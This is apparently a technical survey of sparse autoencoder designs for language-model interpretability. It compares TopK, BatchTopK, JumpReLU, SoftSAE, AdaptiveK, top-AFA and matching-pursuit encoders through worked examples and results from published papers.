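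Suppose the scores for "the" belong to the next layer, and zeroing an earlier latent has the effect described at the start of this section, lowering the second score to 0.35 and raising the third to 0.36. With k = 2, the methods predict:

| | First latent | Second latent | Third latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Standard graph's prediction | 3.0 | 0.35 | 0 |
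| Margin graph's prediction | 3.0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| True result | 3.0 | 0 | 0.36 |

Li measures the error as the length of the difference between the predicted and true changes, divided by the length of the true change. A perfect prediction scores 0 and a prediction of no change scores 1. The standard graph scores 0.93 here, which is barely better than predicting no change.

The real SAEs had a similar problem. On the main Pythia-70M pair, the median error after zeroing one latent was 0.739 for the standard graph and 0.121 for the margin graph. The latents that switched on or off, which the standard graph handles badly, accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations across the five TopK pairs.

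Comparing each predicted score with the old cutoff removes little of the error, because the cutoff moves too. In the example, the old cutoff is 0.4, so this method would correctly switch off the second latent but fail to switch on the third. On the main pair, pooled over three intervention strengths, the median error was 0.564 for the standard graph, 0.516 with the old cutoff and 0.033 for the margin graph. Most of the improvement therefore comes from re-ranking the latents.

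The margin graph is exact when the part of the network between the two SAEs responds linearly to the intervention. This assumption holds less well for larger interventions. When Li zeroed all 16 active latents at once on the main pair, the margin graph's error was 0.670, slightly worse than the standard graph's 0.631. The margin graph was also slower than recomputing the exact result on a graphics processor, taking 10.3 milliseconds for 48 interventions compared with 2.9 milliseconds.

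Latents just below the cutoff also affect comparisons between SAEs. Li trained SAEs from different random seeds and tried to reconstruct one SAE's attribution graph from another's by expressing each latent's weights as a combination of weights from the second SAE. This reproduced 85% of the squared strength of the connections between active latents using all of the second SAE's latents, but 47% using only its active ones. Adding back the tenth of inactive latents nearest the cutoff recovered 73% of the difference, compared with 11% for a random tenth. Two SAEs trained on the same network can therefore seem to differ partly because similar directions fall on opposite sides of their cutoffs.

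### Better predictions of latents, worse predictions of output

The margin graph's advantage did not extend to predicting the model's behavior. Li tested this with prompts such as "The author near the cabinets", after which the model should prefer "is" to "are". Li changed one latent at layer 3, inserted each graph's predicted activations at layer 4, and compared the resulting change in the model's preference with the true change.

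| Activations inserted at layer 4 | Mean error in the predicted change |
|---|---|
| Standard graph's prediction | 0.146 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact activations | 0.269 |
| Margin graph's prediction | 0.285 |

Even the exact activations did worse than predicting no change, so the margin graph's remaining errors cannot be the main cause. The main cause is the part of the activation vector that the SAE does not reconstruct. In the running example, the true activation vector moves by 0.05 along d₂ and 0.06 along d₃, a distance of about 0.08. The reconstruction loses 0.4 along d₂ and gains 0.36 along d₃, a distance of about 0.54, which is about seven times as far. The SAE's error cancels the excess because it now contains the 0.35 along d₂ and no longer contains the 0.3 along d₃.

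Li's test kept the SAE's error from before the intervention, so nothing cancelled the jump. In the real TopK SAEs, the latents that switched on or off produced a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the model's own. A latent that switches on may therefore show little about what the network itself did. The output test covered one pair of SAEs and one task, but the mechanism should arise elsewhere because it follows from how TopK discards scores.

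### Which results apply to thresholds

A plain ReLU largely avoids these jumps. When a score moves from −0.01 to 0.01, the activation rises only from 0 to 0.01. On a public pair of ReLU SAEs, Li found that zeroing a latent moved at least one latent in the next layer across zero in 69% of cases, but the latents that crossed carried only 5% of the squared change. The standard graph's median error was 0.075, about a tenth of its error on the TopK pairs. The two functions would lead one to expect this contrast, although the ReLU and TopK SAEs also differed in their training. ReLU is continuous because it subtracts the cutoff from every active latent, which also causes shrinkage.

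JumpReLU avoids shrinkage by leaving scores above its threshold unchanged, so its activations jump as TopK's do. With a threshold of 1.0, when a score falls from 1.01 to 0.99, the activation drops from 1.01 to 0. Huang and colleagues found that in one JumpReLU SAE from Gemma Scope, 61.8% of the 10% of activations nearest the threshold disappeared under a paraphrase, compared with 1.5% of the 10% farthest from it. The link between small margins and unreliable latents therefore seems to hold for thresholds too.

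The effect of competition should not carry over to JumpReLU, because a JumpReLU latent's threshold stays the same whatever the other latents do. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* offers some support for this from SAEs trained with random noise added to their scores. At the weakest noise level, 29% of the TopK latents active in either of two passes over the same token were active in both, compared with 71% for JumpReLU, with a similar number of active latents. The test was severe, because the noise was at least 80 times the typical gap at the TopK cutoff, and the SAEs all came from one small model.

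For attribution graphs, a fixed threshold should make it easier to predict which latents will switch on, since each latent's predicted score only has to be compared with that latent's threshold. The reconstruction would still have jumps. Li describes this version of the margin graph but did not measure any JumpReLU SAEs, and both of Li's models were far smaller than the models whose JumpReLU SAEs researchers usually download.

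## A budget shared across a batch: BatchTopK

TopK gives every input the same number of active latents, even though a word like "Canada" needs more than "the". *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead applies the budget to a whole training batch. It keeps the k × B largest scores across a batch of B inputs and sets the rest to zero. Inputs still have k active latents on average, but a single input can have more or fewer. The loss is the same as TopK's, including the AuxK term for dead latents.

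With k = 2, a batch containing "the" and "Canada" has a budget of four latents. The four largest scores are 5.0, 4.0, 3.0 and 2.5, so "the" gets one latent and "Canada" gets three:

| | Active on "the" | Active on "Canada" | Squared error for "the" | Squared error for "Canada" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2 | 2 | 0.14 | 8.66 | 8.80 |
| BatchTopK | 1 | 3 | 0.30 | 2.41 | 2.71 |

Because the directions are at right angles, no other choice of four latents gives a lower total.

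*Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference between TopK and BatchTopK in terms of a multiplier, which acts like the λ of an L0 penalty. The multiplier is how much squared error a latent must remove to be worth activating. TopK implies a separate multiplier for each input, which in the example is between 0.09 and 0.16 for "the" and between 6.25 and 16 for "Canada". BatchTopK implies one multiplier for the whole batch, here between 2.25 and 6.25.

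### A fixed threshold after training

Under this rule, the latents active on a token depend on the other tokens in the batch. Suppose "Canada" shares its batch with a token that has scores of 6.0, 5.5 and 4.5. The four largest scores are now 6.0, 5.5, 5.0 and 4.5, so "Canada" keeps only one latent. Its squared error rises from 2.41 to 24.66, although its activation vector is unchanged.

That would be awkward for anyone using the SAE to study a network, so Bussmann and colleagues use the batch rule only in training. Afterwards they replace it with a fixed threshold, the smallest activation kept in a batch, averaged over many batches. In the two batches above, the smallest kept activations are 2.5 and 4.5, so the threshold is 3.5 and "Canada" always keeps its scores of 5.0 and 4.0. This makes the SAE a JumpReLU SAE with the same threshold for every latent.

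A fixed threshold no longer guarantees the budget. At 3.5, "the" has no active latents, and the three tokens average 1.67 instead of 2. The cutoff should vary much less between real batches, which contain thousands of tokens. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) used batches of 4,096 tokens with k = 32, so the cutoff was the smallest of about 131,000 selected activations. The thresholds of its six SAEs were between 0.741 and 0.787.

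The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) includes the single threshold in the standard definition of BatchTopK, and Decode Research's software library automatically saves BatchTopK SAEs in JumpReLU form. The library's guide recommends BatchTopK as easy to train and labels plain TopK a legacy design. Each latent can also have its own threshold, set after training. To get reproducible counts of how often latents fire together, *MetaSAEs* (2026) used 5 million tokens to find thresholds at which each latent fired about as often as it had under BatchTopK.

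### Results on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B

Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 1 billion tokens and budgets of 16, 32 and 64. On GPT-2, with 12,288 latents, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than both TopK and JumpReLU at all three budgets, and its reconstructions harmed the model's predictions less. With the budget fixed at 32, it also beat TopK at most of the widths tested, from 3,072 to 24,576 latents.

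On Gemma, with 16,384 latents, BatchTopK again beat TopK at every budget. It also reconstructed the activations better than JumpReLU at every budget. It harmed the model's predictions less than JumpReLU at k = 16, but more at k = 32 and 64.

The comparison may be unfair to JumpReLU because the researchers used Google DeepMind's original training method, which *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports needs about 2 billion tokens to work well. BatchTopK has a clearer practical advantage in that, like TopK, it has no λ to tune. The researchers did not test whether BatchTopK's latents were interpretable, but they expected them to be about as interpretable as TopK's because the designs are very similar.

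In the trained SAE, some tokens had one active latent and others had more than 80. Many of the lowest counts came from the marker that opens each passage, which carries almost no information. But this marker can explain only a small part of the improvement. Passages were up to 128 tokens long, so with k = 32, using 31 fewer latents on the marker gives each other token in a full passage only about a quarter of a latent more. Most of the benefit must come from differences among ordinary tokens.

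### Budgets for latents instead of inputs

Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, treats sparsity as a problem of matching tokens with latents, with a limited number of matches per batch. TopK allows each token k matches. Mutual Choice limits only the total, so it is essentially the same as BatchTopK, though Ayonrinde developed it independently. Feature Choice gives each latent a quota of tokens and activates it on those where its score is highest.

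In the running example, suppose the first latent has a quota of two tokens and the second and third have one each. Feature Choice then keeps 5.0 and 3.0 for the first latent, 4.0 for the second and 2.5 for the third, exactly as BatchTopK does. Equal quotas work badly. If every latent has a quota of one token, the five latents with positive scores all fire on "Canada", where their scores are higher. No latent fires on "the", and the total error is 9.30, even though there are five activations instead of four.

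Real latents also differ greatly in how often they fire. Ayonrinde ranked the latents in OpenAI's public SAEs by frequency and found that the frequencies roughly followed a Zipf distribution, as word frequencies do. For SAEs on GPT-2 Small, frequency was roughly proportional to 1/(rank + 6.8), so the most frequent latent fires about 129 times as often as the thousandth. Quotas in these proportions preserved over 10 percentage points more of the model's performance than equal quotas did.

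The rarest latents fired even less than this pattern predicts. Ayonrinde suspected they were becoming dead, because a latent that seldom fires gets little training, and so extended AuxK to latents that are in the rarest quarter and fire less than 60% as often as predicted. Training used Mutual Choice with this extra loss, followed by an optional second phase with Feature Choice.

On layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, both methods preserved more of the model's performance than TopK at the same sparsity. Ayonrinde also reports no dead latents with Feature Choice, even in SAEs with 16 million and 34 million latents. This is largely because Feature Choice activates each latent on its highest-scoring tokens even if those scores are low, so the absence of dead latents isn't evidence that the latents represent anything useful. In the smallest comparison, with about 6,000 latents, TopK had no dead latents either.

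### Adjusting offsets towards a firing rate

In a large batch, a quota of tokens amounts to a target firing rate. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, control this rate through each latent's offset c, since lowering the offset lowers all of the latent's scores. Gradient descent trains the other parameters, while a separate routine called bias adaptation adjusts the offsets every 50 steps:

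1. Measure the share of recent inputs on which each latent fired.
2. If a latent fired more often than its target, lower its offset by a small fraction of its highest recent score.
3. If it fired on fewer than one input in a million, raise its offset by a small fraction of the average highest score in its group.

The latents are grouped because a single target cannot suit both common and rare features. By default, ten equal-sized groups have targets from 10% down to 0.1%. The targets work more like ceilings, because the routine adjusts a latent only if its firing rate is above its target or below one in a million. If all of the roughly 66,000 latents in the experiments had fired at their targets, about 1,600 would have been active per token. The SAE had similar sparsity and reconstruction error to a TopK SAE with k = 300, so most latents must have fired far less often than their targets.

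Chen and colleagues tested the method on three layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. At the same sparsity, it reconstructed activations about as well as TopK and better than an L1 penalty, and ten groups did better than one. With at least ten groups and a large enough highest target, changing the number of groups or the lowest target had little effect on the results.

They also checked whether SAEs trained from three random seeds had similar latents. Bias adaptation gave more consistent latents than TopK, but the L1 penalty gave even more consistent ones in three of four comparisons. These comparisons covered only the 0.3% or 0.05% of latents (about 200 or 33) that stood out most by their peak activations, so they give little evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

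### A guarantee of recovery, and its conditions

Chen and colleagues also proved that a simplified version of their algorithm recovers every feature in a certain kind of data. With high probability, every feature will have a latent whose direction closely matches it after a fixed number of training steps. Hillar and Sommer's earlier theorem gives conditions under which a dictionary that fits the data must be the right one, but it doesn't provide a training procedure for finding that dictionary.

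The proof assumes that each activation vector is a sum of a few features with positive strengths, and that the features point in random directions, which makes them nearly perpendicular when there are many dimensions. The features must also be about equally common, and strong enough on a reasonable share of the inputs where they occur. Finally, among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature must be well below 1/√n, where n is the number of features.

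Language is unlikely to meet this last condition, which limits the overlap to 0.4% with 65,536 features. A feature for Canada would violate it if a more general feature for countries were usually active at the same time. The condition also seems to matter in practice, at least for this method. In simulations with 256 features, recovery dropped sharply as the overlap approached the limit of 6.25%.

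The theorem also requires a very wide SAE. With three equally strong features on each input, and ignoring lower-order terms, the formula requires at least n^2.5 latents, or about a million for 256 features. The simulations succeeded with 2,048. Chen and colleagues suggest that fewer latents were enough because latents in a real SAE influence one another. Once one latent has learned a feature, the feature disappears from the reconstruction error, so other latents are less likely to learn it. The proof excludes this interaction by making each latent's contribution to the reconstruction negligible. It also keeps the offsets fixed throughout training, so it does not cover the adaptation step.

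### Do larger scores matter more?

BatchTopK compares scores across latents and tokens, so it assumes that larger scores matter more. Ayonrinde calls this the "Monotonic Importance Heuristic" and notes that a weak activation can sometimes be essential in its context. JumpReLU relies on this assumption less because each latent has its own threshold, so different latents can have scores on different scales.

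*Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* argues that JumpReLU should therefore be better in theory, if latents need different thresholds. *Sparse but Wrong* offers some evidence that they do. As L0 rose, BatchTopK's threshold fell, as expected when more latents have to pass it. JumpReLU's thresholds and encoder offsets rose instead, and the thresholds varied more from latent to latent. The paper suggests that this variation helps explain why JumpReLU works better at high L0.

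*Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that BatchTopK has a related problem, the "activation lottery", in which latents with rare but very strong activations take up the budget and crowd out latents that fire more steadily. Its alternative, Sampled-SAE, ranks the latents by their scores across the whole batch, then applies BatchTopK to only the highest-ranked ones.

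On layer 6 of Pythia-160M, the best versions did better than BatchTopK at sparse probing with five latents. They also reduced feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on some of its cases because more specific latents fire instead. BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error and the best combination of error and automated interpretability.

The explanation for these gains is doubtful. One of the two most successful rankings uses the Euclidean norm of a latent's scores across the batch. This ranking favours a latent with an activation of 100 on 5% of tokens over one with an activation of 10 on half of them, because the first has an average squared activation of 500 and the second has 50. Oozeer and colleagues say that it favours the second. The other ranking uses the square of the same norm plus a constant, so it puts the latents in the same order. Restricting the number of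 latents available to a batch may be useful, but these rankings do not exclude rare, strong activations in the way the paper describes.

### Ranking by direction

A latent can also have a high score because the activation vector is long. Leaving offsets aside, the score is the product of the encoder row's length, the activation vector's length and the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose "Canada" shares a batch with a vector that points in the same direction but is twice as long. The longer vector has scores of 10.0, 8.0, 5.0, 3.0 and 0.8, so with k = 2 it keeps three latents and "Canada" keeps one.

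This division helps reduce the squared error, because errors on the longer vector are larger, but it is less suited to how the language model uses the vectors. Many recent models rescale each vector in the residual stream to a standard length before passing it to an attention block or MLP, so the two vectors would have almost the same effect on the next block. Naihin and Stambler (2026) tested this in *Size Doesn't Matter* by exchanging the directions or the lengths of pairs of activation vectors in Qwen3-8B. Exchanging directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as exchanging lengths.

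They therefore changed the score and left BatchTopK as it was:

sᵢ = t × ‖x − b‖ᵃ × cos(x − b, wᵢ) + cᵢ

Here t is a learned scale, and a sets how much a vector's length affects its scores. With a = 1, the score is proportional to length, as in an ordinary SAE, and with a = 0 it depends only on direction. When all latents shared one learned value of a, that value settled at about 0.26. Doubling a vector's length then raises its scores by about 20%, and in the example each vector keeps two latents. In another version, where each latent has its own a, the values averaged 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5, but they started at zero in training, which may have kept them low.

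The main test used layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, with 65,536 latents, k = 80 and 500 million training tokens. Both kinds of SAE explained about 77% of the variance. For sparse probing, Naihin and Stambler predicted labels such as a text's language or topic from the single best latent. Average accuracy rose from 66.7% with the ordinary score to 81.3% with the version that has a separate a for each latent. They then repeated the comparison at five budgets with 50 million tokens:

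| k | Probing accuracy, ordinary score | Probing accuracy, cosine score | Interpretable latents, ordinary score | Interpretable latents, cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.3% | 73.3% | 53.0% | 49.5% |
| 20 | 69.5% | 78.2% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| 40 | 67.8% | 79.2% | 35.0% | 32.5% |
| 80 | 73.1% | 81.6% | 35.0% | 30.0% |
| 160 | 69.3% | 78.8% | 18.0% | 21.5% |

The probing gain was between 8.0 and 11.4 percentage points at every budget, but individual latents were no easier to interpret in an automated test. With 200 latents per SAE, the differences between the two scores were within sampling error. For both scores, the share of interpretable latents was much lower at k = 160 than at k = 10.

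The exact size of the probing gain is uncertain. In another experiment with nominally the same settings as the k = 80 row, the ordinary SAE's accuracy was 53.0% rather than 73.1%, and the gain was 11.8 points. The gain also varies between tasks. In the main test, accuracy at identifying languages rose from 64.4% to 99.2%, while accuracy at judging sentiment fell from 91.5% to 88.0%.

Competition between tokens in a batch is only part of the cause. With ordinary TopK, a vector's length scales all its scores equally and so has little effect on their ranking, yet the cosine score still raised accuracy from 73.1% to 80.2%. However, the ordinary SAE in that comparison was a weak baseline because 92% of its latents were dead.

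Naihin and Stambler attribute most of the gain to features that the ordinary SAE never learns. They matched latents that had similar directions and activations in the two SAEs. Using only the matched latents reduced the gain from 14.9 points to 2.0. In the ordinary SAE, 86% of the unmatched latents' activations occurred on the longest quarter of activation vectors, which suggests that those latents respond largely to length.

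But another of their experiments suggests a different explanation. They applied the cosine score to a trained ordinary SAE without retraining it. Its probing accuracy rose from 69.4% to 76.3%, almost the same as the 76.6% of an SAE trained with the cosine score, while its explained variance fell from 71% to 60%. The ordinary SAE must therefore have learned directions useful for these tasks, even if its own scores made them harder to use.

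The benefit also depends on the model. It was only 3.4 points on Gemma 2 2B and disappeared in the deeper layers of three models that use LayerNorm, an older form of normalization that subtracts each vector's mean before rescaling it. Naihin and Stambler could not train JumpReLU SAEs to a comparable L0 with 50 million tokens, so it is unclear whether the cosine score would help when each latent learns its own threshold.

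## A budget predicted for each input: SoftSAE and related designs

BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary between inputs, but based only on the size of the latents' scores. *SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) calls this variation "largely incidental", because several high scores can reflect redundancy or noise instead of several concepts. The paper argues that the number should depend on how many concepts an input contains. For example, a photograph of a man in sunglasses showing off his lobsters needs more latents than one of an eagle against the sky.

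In the earlier example of overlapping directions, a BatchTopK threshold low enough to admit all three latents reconstructs the vector (3, 3, 0) with a squared error of 16, while a budget of one latent would leave an error of 2. Keeping only the first two latents would reconstruct the vector exactly, but no budget selects that pair, because selection by score always takes the third latent, (⅔, ⅔, ⅓), first. Predicting k can therefore limit the error from redundant latents, but it doesn't choose better ones.

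When directions are at right angles, as in the running example, a predicted budget cannot improve on BatchTopK, which already divides the latents among inputs optimally.

### How SoftSAE sets the budget

SoftSAE adds a second small network, the predictor, which reads the activation vector x and outputs a single number u(x). The budget for that input is

k̂ = k_max / (1 + e^(−u(x)))

The predicted budget always lies between 0 and k_max. In the experiments, k_max is twice the target average k. The predictor has one hidden layer as wide as the dictionary, so it increases the number of weights in the SAE by about half. Its first-layer weights start as a copy of the encoder's.

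The predictor cannot learn through ordinary TopK, since a small change in k̂ usually leaves the set of active latents as it was. During training, SoftSAE instead uses a soft selection called LapSum, which multiplies each score sᵢ by a weight pᵢ between 0 and 1:

- pᵢ = 1 − ½e^(−(sᵢ − B)/t) if sᵢ is above B
- pᵢ = ½e^((sᵢ − B)/t) otherwise

The method chooses the barrier B so that the weights add up to k̂, which need not be a whole number. The temperature t sets how sharply the weights fall from 1 to 0 around the barrier. For "Canada" with k̂ = 3, the weights are approximately:

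| Score | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at t = 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Weight at t = 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Raising k̂ from 3 to 3.1 at t = 0.5 lowers the barrier slightly, and most of the extra 0.1 goes to the third and fourth latents. This improves the reconstruction a little, so the error now has a slope with respect to k̂ that gradient descent can use to train the predictor.

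On reconstruction error alone, training would push every budget towards the maximum. SoftSAE therefore adds a penalty on K, the average predicted budget:

penalty = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(β(K − k)))

This function, called softplus, is close to zero when K is well below the target k and close to K − k when K is well above it. The slope of the simpler penalty max(0, K − k) jumps from 0 to 1 at the target, where training should settle. With β = 5, as in the experiments, the softplus slope rises smoothly from 0.007 one latent below the target to 0.5 at the target and 0.993 one latent above it. Because the penalty applies only to the average, "Canada" can have a large budget if words like "the" have small ones.

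The penalty controls average L0 only approximately. In the trained SAEs, L0 was 5% to 10% below the target on a language model and 2% to 7% above it on an image model.

### Information in tiny weights

Because soft selection gives every latent a weight above zero, an SAE can pass a good deal of information to the decoder through many latents with tiny weights. A thousand latents with a weight of 0.001 each use only one unit of the budget, so the SAE appears sparse by the sum of its weights even though it isn't. The information is lost once hard selection sets those weights to zero.

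Lowering the temperature shrinks the stray weights without removing them, and Stępień and colleagues found that very low temperatures also made the calculation numerically unstable. They therefore finish training with the hard rule. For the last 10,000 of about 146,000 steps on the language model, they freeze the predictor, round k̂ to a whole number and keep exactly that many latents. This gives the encoder and decoder time to adapt to reconstruction from only the selected latents.

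An SAE trained with a soft selection can perform badly when evaluated with a hard one. *LaPrune* (Antczak, Wojciechowicz and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on an image classifier and evaluated them with a hard limit of 32 active latents. An SAE trained with LapSum at a fixed temperature of 1 had a squared error 7.9 times the variance of the data, far worse than predicting the mean.

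The difficulty with a fixed temperature is that its effect depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score makes the selection harder, meaning closer to all-or-nothing, even if t stays the same. LaPrune replaces t with a hardness setting γ:

γ = (Σpᵢ² − k²/n) / (k − k²/n)

Here n is the number of latents. γ is 0 when all the weights are equal and 1 when k weights are 1 and the rest are 0. The weights for "Canada" at t = 0.5 give γ = 0.77. LaPrune takes k and γ as given and solves for both the barrier and the temperature, so rescaling the scores leaves the weights unchanged.

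With γ fixed at 0.9, the error after switching to hard selection was 0.35 times the variance. Antczak and colleagues' hard top-k baseline had an error of 1.16 times the variance, which is worse than predicting the mean, so we can learn little from the comparison about a well-trained TopK SAE. LaPrune doesn't predict k either, but it could replace the selection step in a design that does.

### SoftSAE's reconstruction results

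Stępień and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They compared SoftSAE with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size. The table gives explained variance, with the measured L0 in brackets:

| Target k | SoftSAE | BatchTopK | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82.1% (18.0) | 83.1% (19.5) | 82.8% (20.0) | 81.8% (19.5) |
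| 40 | 84.6% (36.7) | 85.7% (38.3) | 85.7% (40.0) | 84.5% (37.2) |
| 80 | 87.4% (74.4) | 88.2% (75.6) | 88.2% (80.0) | 86.9% (75.0) |
| 160 | 89.1% (152.7) | 90.4% (150.6) | 90.4% (160.0) | 89.2% (149.3) |
| 320 | 92.0% (302.4) | 92.8% (302.3) | 92.7% (320.0) | 91.4% (297.3) |

SoftSAE explained less variance than BatchTopK at every budget. At k = 320, the two had almost the same L0, but SoftSAE left about 11% more of the variance unexplained, so differences in L0 cannot account for the gap. SoftSAE also took about 6 hours to train, compared with 2.5 for the other designs, mainly because of the soft selection. Stępień and colleagues warn that this step becomes a bottleneck in large dictionaries, such as those with around 65,000 latents.

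The designs performed more similarly on image embeddings from CLIP, a model that represents pictures and captions in the same space. With a target of 100 active latents, SoftSAE explained 90.6% of the variance using 104, TopK 90.4% using 100, and BatchTopK 91.2% using 108.

The Gemma results also give a rough idea of the gain from letting the count vary. At k = 40 and above, BatchTopK matched TopK's explained variance with 4% to 6% fewer active latents. This reduction is small and requires no predictor, so a case for SoftSAE has to rest on the quality of its latents. SoftSAE had less feature absorption than both BatchTopK and TopK at these budgets, but the comparison doesn't show that the varying budget is the cause, because soft selection also changes how the encoder and dictionary learn.

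### Which inputs receive large budgets

The predicted budgets follow an intuitive idea of complexity. The ImageNet photographs with the smallest budgets mostly showed one object on a plain background, and many were of birds. Those with the largest budgets mostly contained several objects or printed text. For text inputs, the budget tended to be larger for sentences that require more context or background knowledge to understand.

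Stępień and colleagues then took images with large budgets and removed parts of them. Covering an area with a black rectangle lowered the budget, as expected. Blurring the area, filling it in to match the background or cropping the image lowered the budget more. They suggest that the predictor partly treats the sharp edges of a rectangle as information.

This makes it doubtful that k̂ counts concepts as a person would. It estimates how many latents are worth using to reconstruct the embedding, and an artificial edge may well require some. The examples also don't show that SoftSAE behaves differently from BatchTopK, which might give more latents to the same crowded pictures. Testing the original objection would require checking whether the predictor gives smaller budgets to inputs with many high but redundant scores.

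### Reading complexity from a probe

A predictor can also learn from external ratings of a text's complexity. In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini rate passages from the Pile between 0 and 10 on qualities such as vocabulary, syntax and density of concepts. They then trained a linear probe, a simple regression, to predict the rating from the language model's activation vector on the passage's last token. On Pythia-70M, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings. A small neural network reached only 0.74, so a linear function seems able to extract most of the information about the rating that the activations contain.

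AdaptiveK converts the predicted rating into a budget between 20 and 320 latents and applies ordinary TopK with that budget. In two published examples, a predicted rating of 3.2 gave a budget of 95, and a rating of 8.9 gave 294. The SAE first trains with the probe frozen. The two then train together, with a penalty that keeps the probe's weights close to their original values so that training on reconstruction error doesn't overwrite what the probe learned about complexity.

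Yao and colleagues report that their design has lower reconstruction error than seven others at the same sparsity, on models from Pythia-70M to the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. However, every SAE in the comparison was trained on only 250,000 activation vectors, one per passage. In batches of 2,048, that is about 122 training steps for a dictionary of 16,384 latents. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion vectors for a dictionary a quarter of that size. The results may therefore show which design learns fastest early in training, and the ranking could change with a normal amount of training.

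The rating is also an indirect guide to the number of latents needed, because it describes a whole passage while the SAE reconstructs the vector for one token. That token may be a comma at the end of a dense physics passage. SoftSAE avoids this mismatch by training its predictor directly on the reconstruction error.

### Matching the length of the input

Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, tried to derive the budget from geometry. If an SAE reconstructs x exactly from directions at right angles to each other, then by Pythagoras' theorem the squared activations add up to the squared length of x. Their rule, top-AFA (for "approximate feature activation"), adds latents from the strongest down and stops where the length of the activation vector is closest to the length of x. An extra loss term, weighted by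 λ, trains the two lengths to match.

The running example shows a problem with this rule. The squared length of "the" is 9.30, and the squared scores add up to 9.00, 9.16, 9.25, 9.29 and 9.30 as latents are added. The sum matches the squared length only when all five latents with positive scores are active, and the same is true for "Canada". The rule therefore removes nothing in the ideal case, where directions don't overlap. It stops earlier only when they do overlap, because the squared scores then include the same part of x more than once.

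Lee and colleagues prove bounds on how far the two lengths can differ, but these become very loose in a wide dictionary. The bounds depend on the largest overlap between any two directions, multiplied by one less than the number of latents. Once this product reaches 1, there is no upper bound on the activations. With 12,288 directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least 0.035, so the product is at least 429.

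In experiments on GPT-2 small, top-AFA activated about 2,000 latents per input at its recommended setting, far more than the input vector has dimensions. Its error was tiny, but on layer 6 a BatchTopK SAE with k = 1,024 had practically the same error with half as many active latents. Top-AFA also still needs tuning. On the same layer, reducing λ from 1/32 to 1/128 cut L0 from 2,037 to 315 but raised the normalized error from 0.0002 to 0.13, while TopK had an error of only 0.026 with 256 active latents.

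### Matching pursuit

SoftSAE, AdaptiveK and top-AFA all change how many latents to keep while still ranking them by their original scores. Matching pursuit, an algorithm from 1993, recalculates the scores after each choice. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, built it into an encoder and called the result MP-SAE. The encoder uses the decoder's own directions and repeats three steps, starting with r = x − b:

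1. Score every latent by the component of r along its direction.
2. Activate the latent with the highest score, using that score as its strength.
3. Subtract the latent's contribution from r.

The directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) overlap, and the vector x = 3.5d₁ + 2.5d₂ = (5, 2) has scores of 5 and 4.6 on them. With one latent, TopK and matching pursuit both keep d₁ at 5, which leaves a remainder of (0, 2) and a squared error of 4. With k = 2, TopK adds d₂ at its full score of 4.6, and the error rises to 10.44 because the two latents partly duplicate each other. Matching pursuit scores d₂ against the remainder, which gives 1.6, and the error falls to 1.44.

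A trained TopK encoder could avoid the duplication here by using rows that differ from the decoder directions. With rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), the scores would be exactly 3.5 and 2.5. But when a dictionary has more directions than dimensions, no fixed set of rows can avoid duplication for every combination of latents. Costa and colleagues argue that encoders with a single scoring step therefore favor dictionaries whose directions overlap little, even if the underlying concepts are correlated.

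Matching pursuit also makes errors. In the example, it gives strengths of 5 and 1.6 instead of 3.5 and 2.5 because it never revises an earlier choice. For the vector (3, 3, 0) from the beginning of this section, it selects the misleading third direction first, as TopK does. It then adds the other two weakly, and its error stops falling at 1.78. That is much lower than TopK's error of 16, but using only the first two latents would have given zero error.

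Each step lowers the squared error by the square of the chosen score, so extra latents never make the reconstruction worse. A user can keep adding latents until the error on each input is small enough. With an error limit of 0.5, this would give one latent to "the" and four to "Canada". The budget then varies by input, as SoftSAE tries to achieve, but without a predictor. Each active latent requires a new round of scoring. The published comparisons with other SAEs mostly fix the number of steps in advance, so they test the sequential choice of latents more than the variable budget.

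On MNIST's handwritten digits, MP-SAE reconstructed images better than ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at every sparsity tested. The latents it selected first often looked like whole digits, and later ones added pen strokes. The latents in its dictionary overlapped more than those in the other SAEs, but the ones it used together on an image overlapped less. A companion paper by the same team, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), found that MP-SAE had higher explained variance at similar sparsity on four large image models, including CLIP and DINOv2. In standard SAEs trained on CLIP's representations of both pictures and captions, most latents responded to only one of the two, while many MP-SAE latents responded to both.

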